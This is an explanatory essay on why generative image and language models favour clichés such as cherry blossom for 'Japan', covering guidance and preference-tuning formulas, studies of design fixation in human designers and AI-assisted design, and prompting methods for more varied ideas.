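A weight w of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and developers usually choose a larger one. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, explain what this aims at. Each noise prediction indicates how the picture would have to change to become more probable. Mathematically, it is proportional to the slope of a log-probability. Mixing two predictions therefore amounts to mixing two log-probabilities with the same weights, w for images that fit the prompt and 1 − w for images in general. Turning the logarithms back into probabilities gives

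$$p_w(x)\ \propto\ p(x\mid c)^{w}\,p(x)^{1-w}\ =\ p(x\mid c)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w-1}$$

Here c is the prompt, p(x|c) is image x's share of the images that fit the prompt, and p(x) is its share of all images. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is how many times more likely the word "Japan" becomes once someone has seen the picture.

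The table applies the formula to the four motifs, with invented shares for all images. The remaining images in the world show other things.

| Motif | Share given "Japan" | Share among all images | Ratio | Share after guidance, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 6% |
| Office | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 4% |
| Cherry blossom | 25% | 1% | 25 | 74% |
| Mount Fuji | 5% | 0.2% | 25 | 15% |

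The formula gives 0.25² ÷ 0.01 = 6.25 for blossom and 0.40² ÷ 0.30 = 0.53 for the street. The four results add up to 8.39, so blossom ends up with 74% and the street with 6%. Guidance favours motifs that distinguish the subject of the prompt from other subjects. The street was the most common motif, but it does little to distinguish Japan because streets are common everywhere.

Guidance concentrates probability around the most common kinds of image for a prompt only when those kinds are also diagnostic. In the table, the most common kind isn't diagnostic, and it nearly disappears. Researchers often leave out this condition. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), for example, describes guidance as concentrating probability around the dominant modes, meaning the most common kinds of image. Blossom and Mount Fuji both have a ratio of 25, so blossom stays five times as common as Fuji however strong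 the guidance is.

Metzer and colleagues also prove that this gain in recognisability shifts the mix of images away from what the model would draw at w = 1. They measure the gain by how much more strongly the images suggest the prompt. No other mix achieves the same gain with a smaller shift, but each further gain requires a larger shift than the last. In the table's example, going from w = 1 to w = 2 shifts the mix by 0.44 units per unit of gain. Going from 2 to 3 shifts it by 1.3 units per unit of gain and raises blossom only from 74% to 83%.

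Pictures from Metzer and colleagues show how stronger guidance can reduce variety. With FLUX.2 Klein-base 4B at a guidance strength of w = 1, images from the same prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, the corgis in space all had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still varied in building and framing even at 13. In an older model, stronger guidance made coral reefs more recognisable by adding more coral. Guidance may also be why other models overuse flags and sombreros, although Metzer and colleagues did not test prompts about countries.

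### Why real samplers miss the target

Guided sampling only approximates this formula. At each step, the sampler combines the noisy version of "images of Japan" with the noisy version of "all images". Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that this gives a different result from combining the clean versions first and then adding noise. Small differences at each step carry over into the next. The 74% for blossom is therefore the target of guidance, and an actual model would produce a different figure.

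The error doesn't have a simple direction. In a one-dimensional example, Metzer and colleagues show a sampler that keeps producing a kind of image that the formula would almost eliminate. In the table, this would mean more streets. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, *What does guidance do?* (2024) finds that, in a simple case, strong guidance pushes the results to the edge of what fits the prompt instead of towards the most common examples. The problem also affects models that fill in missing pieces instead of removing noise from continuous pictures. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found a mismatch in these models at every strength of guidance.

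Pfrommer and colleagues also question the starting assumption. A model's images without a prompt are usually much worse than its images with one, so its representation of "all images" may be little more than a blur. They therefore treat it as a single broad cloud, and the images for a prompt as several clusters at equal distances from its centre. This lets them calculate the exact result of guided sampling. Guidance pushes each cluster away from the centre, which exaggerates its distinctive features, and pulls the results towards one prototypical image, the one the model would make if the starting noise were zero.

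The researchers tested the pull towards the prototype on FLUX-Klein-9B. They chose prompts whose images divided almost evenly between two versions at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated images from the same 512 starting noises at different strengths of guidance. The version that matched the prototype became more common as guidance increased, but the other never disappeared. Their prototype is an approximation, because a starting noise of exactly zero often gave damaged pictures and they instead removed only the coarse structure of the noise.

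The ratio in the formula does not predict this loss of variety. A horse facing left is no more recognisable as a horse than one facing right, so the formula would leave the two versions evenly divided. If real samplers favour one version anyway, a guided model might also drop Mount Fuji in favour of blossom, or the reverse, depending on which is in the prototype. Anyone with an open model could check this by generating images of Japan at several guidance strengths, with the same seeds, and counting the motifs.

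### When raters prefer the familiar

Preference tuning changes the model itself. Supervised training copies the examples it receives, but reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model has another target. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes it as a version of the starting model tilted towards higher rewards. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

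Here π₀ is the base model, π is the tuned model and r(x) is the reward for output x. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible result has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting method, ask what happens if raters like familiar answers. They divide the reward into the output's real quality u(x) and a bonus for being typical, using the base model's own log-probability as the measure of typicality:

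$$r(x)=u(x)+\alpha\log\pi_0(x)$$

Inserting this into the previous formula turns the bonus into an additional power of π₀:

$$\pi^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{\,u(x)/\beta}$$

If several outputs are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative shares. When α equals β, the power is 2, so tuning squares the base model's shares and rescales them to add up to 1. The table shows the results for the shares in the earlier example and for a base model that already favours blossom.

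| Motif | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 40% | 51% | 20% | 14% |
| Office | 30% | 29% | 15% | 8% |
| Cherry blossom | 25% | 20% | 40% | 56% |
| Mount Fuji | 5% | 1% | 25% | 22% |

The same bias favours the street in the first model and blossom in the second. On this account, preference tuning makes frequent motifs more frequent, whether or not they identify the country, so it makes cherry blossom the default only if blossom was already the most common answer.

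The shares change when a user runs the tuned model with guidance. If tuning leaves the model's distribution over all images unchanged, applying guidance at w = 2 to the first model's tuned shares gives 76% blossom, 17% streets, 6% offices and less than 1% Mount Fuji. Tuning has nearly removed Mount Fuji, the rare motif, and guidance has reduced the share of streets and offices, which could be anywhere. Blossom dominates because it is both fairly common and easy to recognise, a combination close to the definition of a cliché.

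### Evidence that raters favour typical text

There are psychological reasons to expect such a bias. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge material that is easy to process as truer and better.

To measure the bias, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to be rated more helpful. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. An answer's odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival.

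This is fairly strong evidence that raters gave higher marks to more predictable text, but weaker evidence that they did so because it was familiar. Raters may instead have preferred clearer or better organised answers, since two equally correct answers can differ in these ways and good writing may be more predictable than clumsy writing.

The supporting test in *Verbalized Sampling* is weaker. Five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs from four datasets. The lowest figure comes from 2,500 pairs, too few to distinguish it from chance. These pairs also weren't matched for correctness, so the models may simply have recognised the better answer. In one dataset, GPT-4 rather than a person judged the answers.

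The estimate of α also can't be used directly in the formula for the power, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the researchers estimated α from the average per token (a word or piece of a word). For an answer of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power is then 1.03, not the 6.7 that 0.57 would give. A power of 1.03 has a modest effect on long texts, whose probabilities differ enormously. If one answer is a billion times as probable as another, the bias increases its advantage by a factor of only 1.8. A smaller β would make the effect larger.

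The measurements show that the bias exists in ratings of text, and the formula shows how it could reduce variety. Neither shows that the bias is the main cause of lost variety. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety while it was being trained to imitate example answers, before preference tuning began. A direct test would tune two copies of one model, one on the original ratings and one on ratings corrected for typicality, and compare the variety of their output.

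It is also unclear whether the result applies to pictures. People who rate posters may find blossom familiar from travel advertisements, even if the base model mostly draws streets. In that case, the bias would favour blossom in both models in the table, and the base model's probabilities would not measure familiarity correctly. Developers who replace raters with an automatic score may have a related problem, since several such scores rose with cultural exaggeration in the CULTIVate tests.

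Skobelev and colleagues point out that a bias shared by the raters persists however much preference data a developer collects.

### Whether collapse is part of the design

Tuning can reduce variety even if raters have no taste for the familiar. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two outputs, a and b, in a perfectly tuned model:

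$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{\,(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The ratio between two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the base model gives two outputs equal probability and β is 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The effect is large even with a much stronger penalty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a poster with cherry blossom, 40% prefer one with shoe lockers, and the base model draws both equally often. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to convert such choices into rewards, gives blossom an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the tuned model draws blossom 98% of the time and lockers 2%, although 40% of raters preferred the lockers.

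The formula does not itself favour clichés. If 60% of the raters had preferred the lockers, the tuned model would have drawn lockers 98% of the time, and the client would have received unusual posters that all looked alike. A weak penalty can even help a rare idea. If the base model draws blossom 250 times as often as lockers, the lockers need a reward advantage of 0.55 to appear as often as blossom when β is 0.1, but only 0.0055 when β is 0.001. At the lower value, raters who valued originality even slightly could change the default, though the new default would soon be as repetitive as the old one.

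When two outputs have exactly the same reward, tuning keeps the base model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as another reason for collapse, because a rare answer stays less likely than an equally good common one. It seems more accurate to call it a failure to add variety, since tuning doesn't change the base model's mix of equally good answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising the average reward and that the penalty only resists it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every output that was possible in the base model keeps some probability. These positions can be reconciled. The reward pulls the model towards the highest-scoring output, and a weak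 penalty doesn't hold it back enough. Other outputs remain possible in theory, but users will never see one with a probability of one in 10⁴³.

These results all describe tuning carried to completion, and developers usually stop well before that. In Olmo 3, the reinforcement learning stage changed the variety of answers only slightly. The formula explains why heavily tuned image models lose variety better than it predicts how much a commercial model has lost.

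### The case for the recognisable symbol

The mathematics of guidance also suggests that cherry blossom can be a reasonable response. A user who adds "Japan" to a request for "a poster" presumably wants the word to change the picture. If the model draws a street that could be in Lyon, the user may think the model ignored the word. Suppose "Japan" occurs in 1% of all captions. With the invented shares above, a picture of blossom has a 25% chance of having "Japan" in its caption, compared with 1.3% for a picture of a street. When the cue is a single word, drawing a picture that makes the word easy to guess is a helpful way to interpret the request.

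People do seem to want some of the expected imagery. If a model avoided every motif that identifies a culture, it would probably get more complaints like those of the Japanese and Iranian raters in the CulturalFrames study, who complained that the images lacked details they expected from their country.

The defence is weaker, however, when the prompt names a country only as the location. Gemini's images of birthday parties in Ireland, for example, included leprechaun hats, which made the pictures easier to recognise as Irish but less accurate.

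People who request creative work also want more than a recognisable subject. The festival poster will have the words "Japanese culture" printed on it, so the picture doesn't have to identify the country, although a torii gate still does that faster than text. The picture could also show what visitors will do at the festival, or give people who have seen many such posters a reason to look at this one.

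Recognisability also can't explain why blossom appears more often than other motifs that identify Japan. Suppose the shoe lockers of public baths appear in 0.1% of the pictures captioned "Japan" and, like blossom, are 25 times as common there as among all images. Guidance at w = 2 then roughly triples both shares, taking blossom from 25% to 74% and the lockers from 0.1% to 0.3%. The lockers identify Japan just as well as blossom does, but they remain rare because they were rare in the captioned pictures.

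A defender of blossom could reply that the ratio describes captions, not the people who will see the poster. Many people outside Japan would not recognise the lockers, so blossom is the better clue for them. That argument doesn't favour blossom in Osaka, where nearly everyone would recognise both, but the prompt doesn't say where the poster will hang.

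## Studies of human designers, working alone and with AI

A designer's first idea for the festival poster would probably be cherry blossom too. Unlike an image model, the designer can supposedly see that the idea is obvious, discard it and look for another. Psychologists have studied both claims, mostly with students and on tasks other than posters. They have much better evidence that people start with obvious ideas than that people reliably move past them.

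### Animals from another planet

*The paradox of creativity in generative AI* (2025) recounts a study in which the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine animals living on another planet. Most of the creatures they drew had eyes, limbs and matching left and right sides. According to Ward, people follow the "path of least resistance", recalling something familiar and modifying it because that takes less effort than inventing something from scratch.

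In a later set of experiments, Ward and colleagues asked 71 students to draw an animal from a planet very different from Earth and then explain what had influenced them. Of the drawings, 99% had at least one familiar sense organ, 97% had at least one familiar limb, and 91% were symmetrical. Forty-five of the students named a particular Earth animal as an influence. Raters gave their creatures an average of 3.18 for originality on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.34 for the other students' creatures.

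The animals that influenced the drawings were mostly the ones that the first group had listed often and early (a correlation of 0.68 across about 70 animals). Influence was not correlated with how good an example of an animal people considered each one to be (−0.01). People therefore seem to start from whatever they would name first, which is also what makes a motif a cliché. Humans were an exception. Only one of the 30 students listed them as an animal, but 12 of the 71 people who drew a creature based it on them.

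Students started from familiar tools even when those tools were impractical for the user. Of those designing for a species without arms or legs, 72% started from an Earth tool such as a hammer, compared with 64% of those who could imagine any species they liked. Students designing for the limbless species often replaced the handle with a mouthpiece or a harness.

Telling people to be creative helped a little. Students who invented a fruit for another planet relied on Earth fruit 66% of the time without special instructions and 62% of the time when told to be as creative as they could. The figure fell to 48% when the researchers told them to use their wildest imagination and not feel bound by fruit on Earth. Both instructions raised originality by about the same amount, from 2.57 to 3.12 and 3.16. People can apparently produce more original work while still starting from something familiar.

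### Later ideas and good first ones

Ward's participants produced only one creature each. When people have to keep producing ideas, their later ones tend to be more original than their early ones, a pattern known as the serial order effect. Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time*, gave 133 students ten minutes to type unusual uses for a brick. Three raters scored every use from 1 to 5 for creativity, without knowing who had typed it or when.

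The students produced 13.6 uses on average, most of them in the first few minutes. Creativity rose sharply over the ten minutes and levelled off slightly towards the end. Most of the ideas were still ordinary, and each rater gave at least three quarters of all the ideas a 1 or a 2.

The traditional explanation is that thoughts spread gradually from close associations to remote ones, so original ideas mainly take time. Beaty and Silvia think that people also notice when an approach isn't working and change it. They cite experiments by Gilhooly and colleagues (2007), in which people thought aloud while listing uses for objects. About 97% began by recalling uses they already knew, which produced the least creative answers. Many never did anything else, but most eventually switched to a better method, such as imagining the object taken apart and finding uses for the pieces. This is fairly direct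 evidence that people can abandon an obvious approach, though it is about methods rather than single ideas.

Students who scored higher on six reasoning tests had better early ideas and improved less over time. They typed their first idea about as quickly as everyone else, so they were not silently working through the obvious answers first. Beaty and Silvia conclude that the serial order effect was effectively absent among the highest scorers, but their coefficients suggest it was only weaker. Creativity rose by 0.112 a minute for a student with average scores and by 0.070 for one who was a standard deviation above average on all six tests. It would stop rising only for a student 2.7 standard deviations above average on every test, and few can have scored that high.

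A larger experiment with 595 participants also found that later ideas were more original. But people who listed fewer ideas tended to have more original ones at any point in the list. The common advice to fill a page with ideas before choosing one is sensible on average, though always discarding the first idea would sometimes mean losing the best one.

The raters in the brick task also judged answers only on novelty, remoteness and cleverness. A torii gate would score badly on those criteria, even if people recognise it quickly on a poster.

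### Designers who copy the example

Clients often show designers examples, such as an earlier poster or a competitor's campaign. In *Design fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith studied how such examples affect design work. They asked final-year engineering students and practising mechanical engineers to produce as many solutions as they could to problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car or a measuring device for blind cooks. Some participants also received a drawing of a possible solution, supposedly to show them the required format.

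Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the group that had seen the drawing produced designs more like it and sometimes copied features that conflicted with the brief. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, meaning "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what the designer comes up with.

Jansson and Smith told participants not to use the faulty features of the example, but the instruction did not reduce copying. This result is the biggest problem for the claim that designers discard the obvious, because it suggests that people can know an idea is bad and still reproduce it.

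Expertise does not fully protect designers from fixation either. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* describes experiments in which Purcell and colleagues found fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own field. If this also applies to graphic design, a poster designer may be more likely to fixate on a well-made poster than on an engineer's drawing.

Other researchers have had some success with teaching. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave 12 teams of master's students three of Jansson and Smith's problems. Teams copied fewer elements of the examples after learning about fixation. With so few teams, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and other experiments with warnings have found no benefit.

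Evidence on how professionals deal with fixation comes mainly from interviews. The thirteen professional designers interviewed for *Fixation and creativity in concept development* thought that experience of varied solutions discouraged fixation and that experience of failed designs encouraged it. Cambridge Network's *Thinking inside the box* reports that reflecting on past episodes of fixation is the most effective way to guard against new ones. This may well be true, but the interviews show only what designers believe works, and nobody measured whether the designers who reflected more copied less.

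Designers also sometimes use clichés knowingly. They may have thought of alternatives and dismissed them, or they may work for a company that prefers solutions it already knows how to produce. If the festival's organisers want cherry blossom, the designer will probably include it.

The experiments support a modest distinction between designers and models. People also begin with the obvious, but they can remember their first idea while they look for a second, and many change their approach when the first one gives poor results. An image model run twenty times on the same prompt starts afresh each time, so its twentieth poster is as likely to be a cliché as its first. The experiments do not show that designers routinely recognise and reject clichés. To test that, researchers would have to record every idea a designer considers for a poster and note which ones the designer keeps.

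### The same problem for people and a model

*The paradox of creativity in generative AI* compares people and a language model on one problem, how to drop a hen's egg from ten metres without breaking it. Earlier research had sorted the possible answers into ten categories. Nearly 80% of people's ideas fall into three categories, cushioning the fall, slowing it down and protecting the egg. The other seven include using living beings, such as a trained animal that catches the egg, and changing the egg's properties, for example by freezing it.

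The 47 human participants, whose average age was 19, had ten minutes. The model, GPT-4o, received the request in 12 separate sessions and was told to propose as many original solutions as possible. The table gives the medians.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 7 | 30 |
| Categories used, out of ten | 4 | 6 |
| Ideas in the three common categories | 5 | 22.5 |
| Ideas in the other seven | 2 | 6 |
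| Share of ideas in the common categories | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Own creativity rating of common ideas (1–7) | 3.92 | 5.22 |
| Own creativity rating of other ideas (1–7) | 4.21 | 5.27 |

GPT-4o produced three times as many unusual ideas as a typical participant, but only because it produced four times as many ideas overall. Most ideas from both fell into the common categories, and the share that did so did not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

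The paper also compares GPT-4o's 76.2% with the human average of 72.1% from eight earlier studies and reports a highly significant difference, but this result rests on a statistical mistake. The test uses 50 averages created by resampling the 12 sessions. The spread of those averages, 3.04 percentage points, already estimates the uncertainty, but the test divides it by the square root of 50, as if there had been 50 independent experiments. Without that division, the model's score is about 1.4 standard errors above the human average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

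People can reportedly tell their original ideas from their ordinary ones, but GPT-4o cannot. In its 12 sessions, GPT-4o rated both kinds as about equally creative. People rated their unusual ideas higher, but only by 0.29 points in this sample and 0.46 points on average in the earlier studies. People therefore seem better at this than GPT-4o, but still not very good at it. The categories are also so broad that baking the egg into a loaf of bread and wrapping it in bubble wrap both count as protecting the egg, so a high creativity rating for the loaf may be justified.

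The paper concludes, without testing it, that telling the model to reject conventional ideas would probably not work because the model can't identify them. The paper also compares only the totals for each list, so it doesn't show whether the model's last ideas were more unusual than its first, as people's tend to be.

Other comparisons have had mixed results, depending on the model and the task. The paper's review of earlier work includes a 2022 experiment in which people beat GPT-3 at thinking of uses for objects, and a 2023 one in which several chatbots did about as well as people. Language models seem to have more trouble with stories. *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which stories written by people passed 85% of 14 expert-designed criteria for creativity, and stories by language models passed between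 9% and 30%. Because of its age, the test is weak evidence about current models.

A model can also match the average person while being far more repetitive than a group of people. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026) describes a classroom exercise by Brian Uzzi, a management professor at Northwestern University. Students had four minutes to write ten words as different from each other as possible, then asked a chatbot to do the same. The students' average score was almost identical to the chatbot's, and a few students did much better.

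Uzzi also analyzed hundreds of thousands of chatbot lists from the same test and found that they mostly used the same 850 or so words. Each list could score well because its ten words were unrelated to one another, even though other lists used the same words. The article does not give the number of words that people use on this test, which would be the fair comparison. Uzzi instead compares the 850 with the roughly 50,000 words in human language.

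### Sketching with an image generator at hand

Designers often look at other pictures before they start drawing. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI images are a good substitute for those pictures. Sixty people with some experience of visual design, mostly students, had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Twenty worked without any aid, 20 could use Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, the version available in May 2023.

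All participants first saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. Two raters who did not know the experiment's purpose counted how many of these features appeared in each sketch. In the statistical model, the effect was 0.32 for Midjourney (89% interval 0.11 to 0.54) and 0.27 for Google Images (0.05 to 0.48). These effects correspond to about 3.3 of the 14 features in a typical sketch made without any aid, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney.

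Both tools therefore increased copying, but the experiment does not show that AI images increased it more than image search did. The tools differed by only about a third of a feature, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues nevertheless write that Midjourney led to more fixation than image search, and *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* repeats this as a finding.

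The evidence on the other measures is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people who used AI produced fewer ideas, with less variety and lower originality. They drew an estimated 19% fewer sketches than people with no aid, but the interval runs from 48% fewer to 30% more. Variety, measured by how many different types of avatar a person drew, was an estimated 25% lower, with an interval from 52% lower to 19% higher. The drop in originality is more certain but tiny. The score, the share of other participants who did not draw the same type of avatar, fell from 0.86 to 0.83.

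The participants' prompts help explain the copying. The prompts averaged only 3.5 words, and 44% contained a word from the written brief, such as "kind" or "caring". More than half mentioned a robot or a chatbot. Of Midjourney's 468 pictures, 44% showed humanoid robots similar to the example. One participant admitted that they would look at the images and "just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

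Sketches shared more features with the example when the Midjourney images generated just before them did too (a correlation of 0.56). The images may have caused the copying, but the correlation could also arise if participants who already had a robot in mind typed "robot", received images of robots and then drew one.

Some participants moved away from the robot but became attached to something else. One typed "goddess", received pictures of women's faces and drew three similar faces. These sketches scored low for fixation because they had little in common with the robot, although they closely followed the AI images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Another participant used the tool closer to how a designer would want to, starting with "dragon", moving on to a robot based on Einstein, then abandoning that for an abstract design.

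A designer working on the festival poster might type the client's request into an image generator and work from the result. Seeing four finished pictures of cherry blossom could then keep the designer on an idea they might have moved past when working alone.

### Advertisements that looked more creative but no more useful

Fu and colleagues studied finished designs instead of sketches. They asked 36 people, mostly students and recent graduates, to make social media advertisements for a research group called the Digital Youth Lab. Everyone worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3 to make images, and for 25 minutes without AI, when they could use their normal software and search for stock images. Half started with AI, so practice should not have favoured either condition.

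Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all 105 eligible advertisements, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each. None of the raters knew which advertisements had involved AI. *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2024), by Fu, Han and colleagues, is an earlier version of the paper and describes the same experiment. It reports only the five clients' ratings and calls the clients experts.

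The table shows how much higher the advertisements made with AI scored. An asterisk marks differences too large to be plausibly due to chance.

| Rating | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.81* | 0.90* |
| Weird | 1.30* | 0.66* |
| Visually appealing | 0.26 | 0.45* |
| Useful | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Represents the organisation | −0.19 | not asked |

Fu and colleagues do not give a unit for these differences. If they are points on the rating scale, AI raised creativity by almost one point out of seven. The estimates for usefulness are close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.3 for the clients and 0.2 for the volunteers, so a large improvement in usefulness is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

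To judge usefulness, clients predicted how well each advertisement would perform, and volunteers predicted whether they would click on it. Real clicks might give a different result. Fu and colleagues cite a field study in which banner advertisements made by AI got more clicks than ones made by people, but it compared AI alone with people alone.

The clients' comments suggest why the two ratings differed. They liked the bright colours and striking compositions of the advertisements made with AI, but found some of them too busy, with text that was hard to read. They also noticed oddities, such as an adult's hand on a child, which one client found disturbing. The designers were not convinced that AI had helped. Asked to choose their best advertisement, 17 of the 36 picked one made with AI and 19 picked one made without it.

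An advertisement can be rated highly creative and still use clichés. The clients praised "flashy colors and cute robots", and a cute robot is a fairly obvious choice for a group that studies young people and technology. But the unaided designers used clichés too. One client complained about the overuse of stock pictures of a white human hand meeting a white robot hand. No one counted the clichés in either set of advertisements, so the experiment can't show which had more.

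Fu and colleagues also tested whether using AI affected the designers' own creative thinking afterwards, and found no overall difference. The 12 people who had never designed with AI before did better on a test of unusual uses for objects after the session with AI, listing 14.3 uses instead of 12.5. This result is weak because the researchers made roughly 40 comparisons, covering about eight measures in the whole sample and in four subgroups, and about two of those would probably have looked significant by chance.

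### Better for one designer, more alike for the group

An AI tool could improve every designer's work and still make their posters more alike. Suppose 20 designers each make a poster about Japan. Working alone, six use cherry blossom and the other 14 each choose a motif that nobody else uses. The chance that two randomly chosen posters share a motif is 8%. Then ten of the designers, including those six, ask a chatbot for something fresher, and it suggests a crane to all ten. The six who had used cherry blossom now have a less obvious motif, but the chance of a match rises to 24%. Rating the posters one at a time would show the improvement but not the increased similarity.

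The best-known evidence for such a trade-off comes from short stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that stories written with help from AI were rated more highly, particularly those by less experienced writers, but were more similar to each other.

Later results disagree on both points. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) in which a language model made different users' ideas more alike, as Doshi and Hauser would predict. But *Creativity in the Age of AI* describes a large experiment, apparently by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which seeing ideas from AI made the group's ideas more varied but did not make individual ideas more creative.

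One possible explanation is that the effect depends on what the AI's suggestions replace. Similar suggestions would make people's work more alike if they replaced ideas drawn from varied experiences, but even a narrow set would add some variety if everyone would otherwise think of cherry blossom. How people use the suggestions probably matters too, since a writer who builds a whole story on one idea from AI depends on it more than someone who sees a few ideas and then adds another. No study has directly tested either explanation.

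The benefit to individuals also varies. Doshi and Hauser found the largest gains among less experienced writers, and Fu and colleagues mention a study in which access to AI worsened the work of people with above-average creative potential. An average over all participants can hide such a difference. The trials with avatars and advertisements can't establish whether AI helps professional designers, because most participants in both were students or other beginners.

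Those two trials also provide little evidence on whether designers who use AI produce work that is more alike. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues compared each sketch with those of all the other participants, including the 40 who had not used Midjourney. The small drop in originality shows that people with Midjourney drew slightly more common types of avatar, but not how much their sketches resembled each other. Fu and colleagues noticed that very bright colours and complex compositions recurred in the advertisements made with AI, and suspect a common "AI style". They did not measure whether those 53 advertisements were more alike than the 52 made without AI, although researchers could still do so using the same designs.

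Some evidence suggests that AI images can widen the range of ideas within a small team. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Kulkarni and colleagues in which 14 pairs of employees designed party invitations, once with image search and once with an image generator. The generator helped them explore more possibilities and build on each other's ideas, but they found its output unpredictable and hard to control in detail. The study compared how the pairs worked and did not test whether the 14 pairs' invitations became more similar. Giving each pair a different company's model might not prevent the invitations from becoming more similar, since different language models often return much the same answers.

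In Uzzi's classroom, the chatbot's effect depended on what students asked it for. Teams that worked on the ten-word test without AI scored higher on average than individuals or the chatbot alone. Adding a chatbot lowered the scores of teams that used it to supply words, while teams that asked it how to approach the task did better than individuals and the chatbot alone. It advised them to choose ten broad categories, such as science, business and art, and think of one word in each. Kellogg Insight doesn't report the number of teams or their scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. The method leaves the choice of words to the students, so two teams that follow the same advice can still produce entirely different lists.

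## Trials of prompting methods for less typical ideas

Uzzi's students got better results from a chatbot when they changed what they asked it for. Several methods for avoiding clichés also change only the request, so anyone can try them without access to the model's internals.

### Asking for originality or for something specific

Adding "make it original" to the prompt is the easiest method to try, but it probably does little. GPT-4o had such an instruction in the egg task and still gave mostly common solutions. A request for originality also has a likely answer. If a model's usual idea of an original Japanese poster is a robot in a kimono, twenty clients who ask for an "original" one may all get the robot.

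Naming specific details should work better. A prompt for numbered wooden shoe lockers in a public bath, seen from a child's height on a winter evening, leaves the model fewer features to fill in with defaults. But the user must already have the idea. The model may also still add a paper lantern above the lockers, or a prompt rewriter may add Mount Fuji outside the window.

Users who don't have an idea yet can vary the request instead. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes seed prompting, which adds a different arbitrary string to each request, and persona prompting, which adds a different imagined person. A retired train driver from Sapporo might suggest a snowbound platform. But a persona can bring its own stereotype, as a grandmother from Kyoto could easily suggest a tea ceremony.

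*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) proposes deciding how the answers will differ before the model writes them. The festival's organisers could write five places, five times of day and five viewpoints on slips of paper, then draw one of each. This gives 125 possible combinations, chosen at random rather than by the model.

### Forbidding the obvious

Forbidding cherry blossom removes one motif but may leave the model's other preferences unchanged. Each remaining motif's share then becomes

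$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)}{1-b}$$

where p(x) is its share before the ban and b is the combined share of everything the user has banned. The table shows what happens to a chatbot with only four ideas for the poster, using invented shares.

| Banned so far | Cherry blossom | Mount Fuji | Torii gate | Shoe lockers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Blossom | – | 60% | 30% | 10% |
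| Blossom and Fuji | – | – | 75% | 25% |
| Blossom, Fuji and torii | – | – | – | 100% |

Banning cherry blossom mostly produces Mount Fuji instead. Banning each new cliché in turn eventually produces the lockers, but with a real model the user would also have to ban cranes, fans, carp and great waves first.

A ban in an image prompt may also backfire, because "no cherry blossom" still contains the words "cherry blossom". Giving the ban to a language model that proposes concepts is probably safer. Some image systems accept a separate list of things to avoid, called a negative prompt, and researchers have tried generating such lists automatically while the system creates the image.

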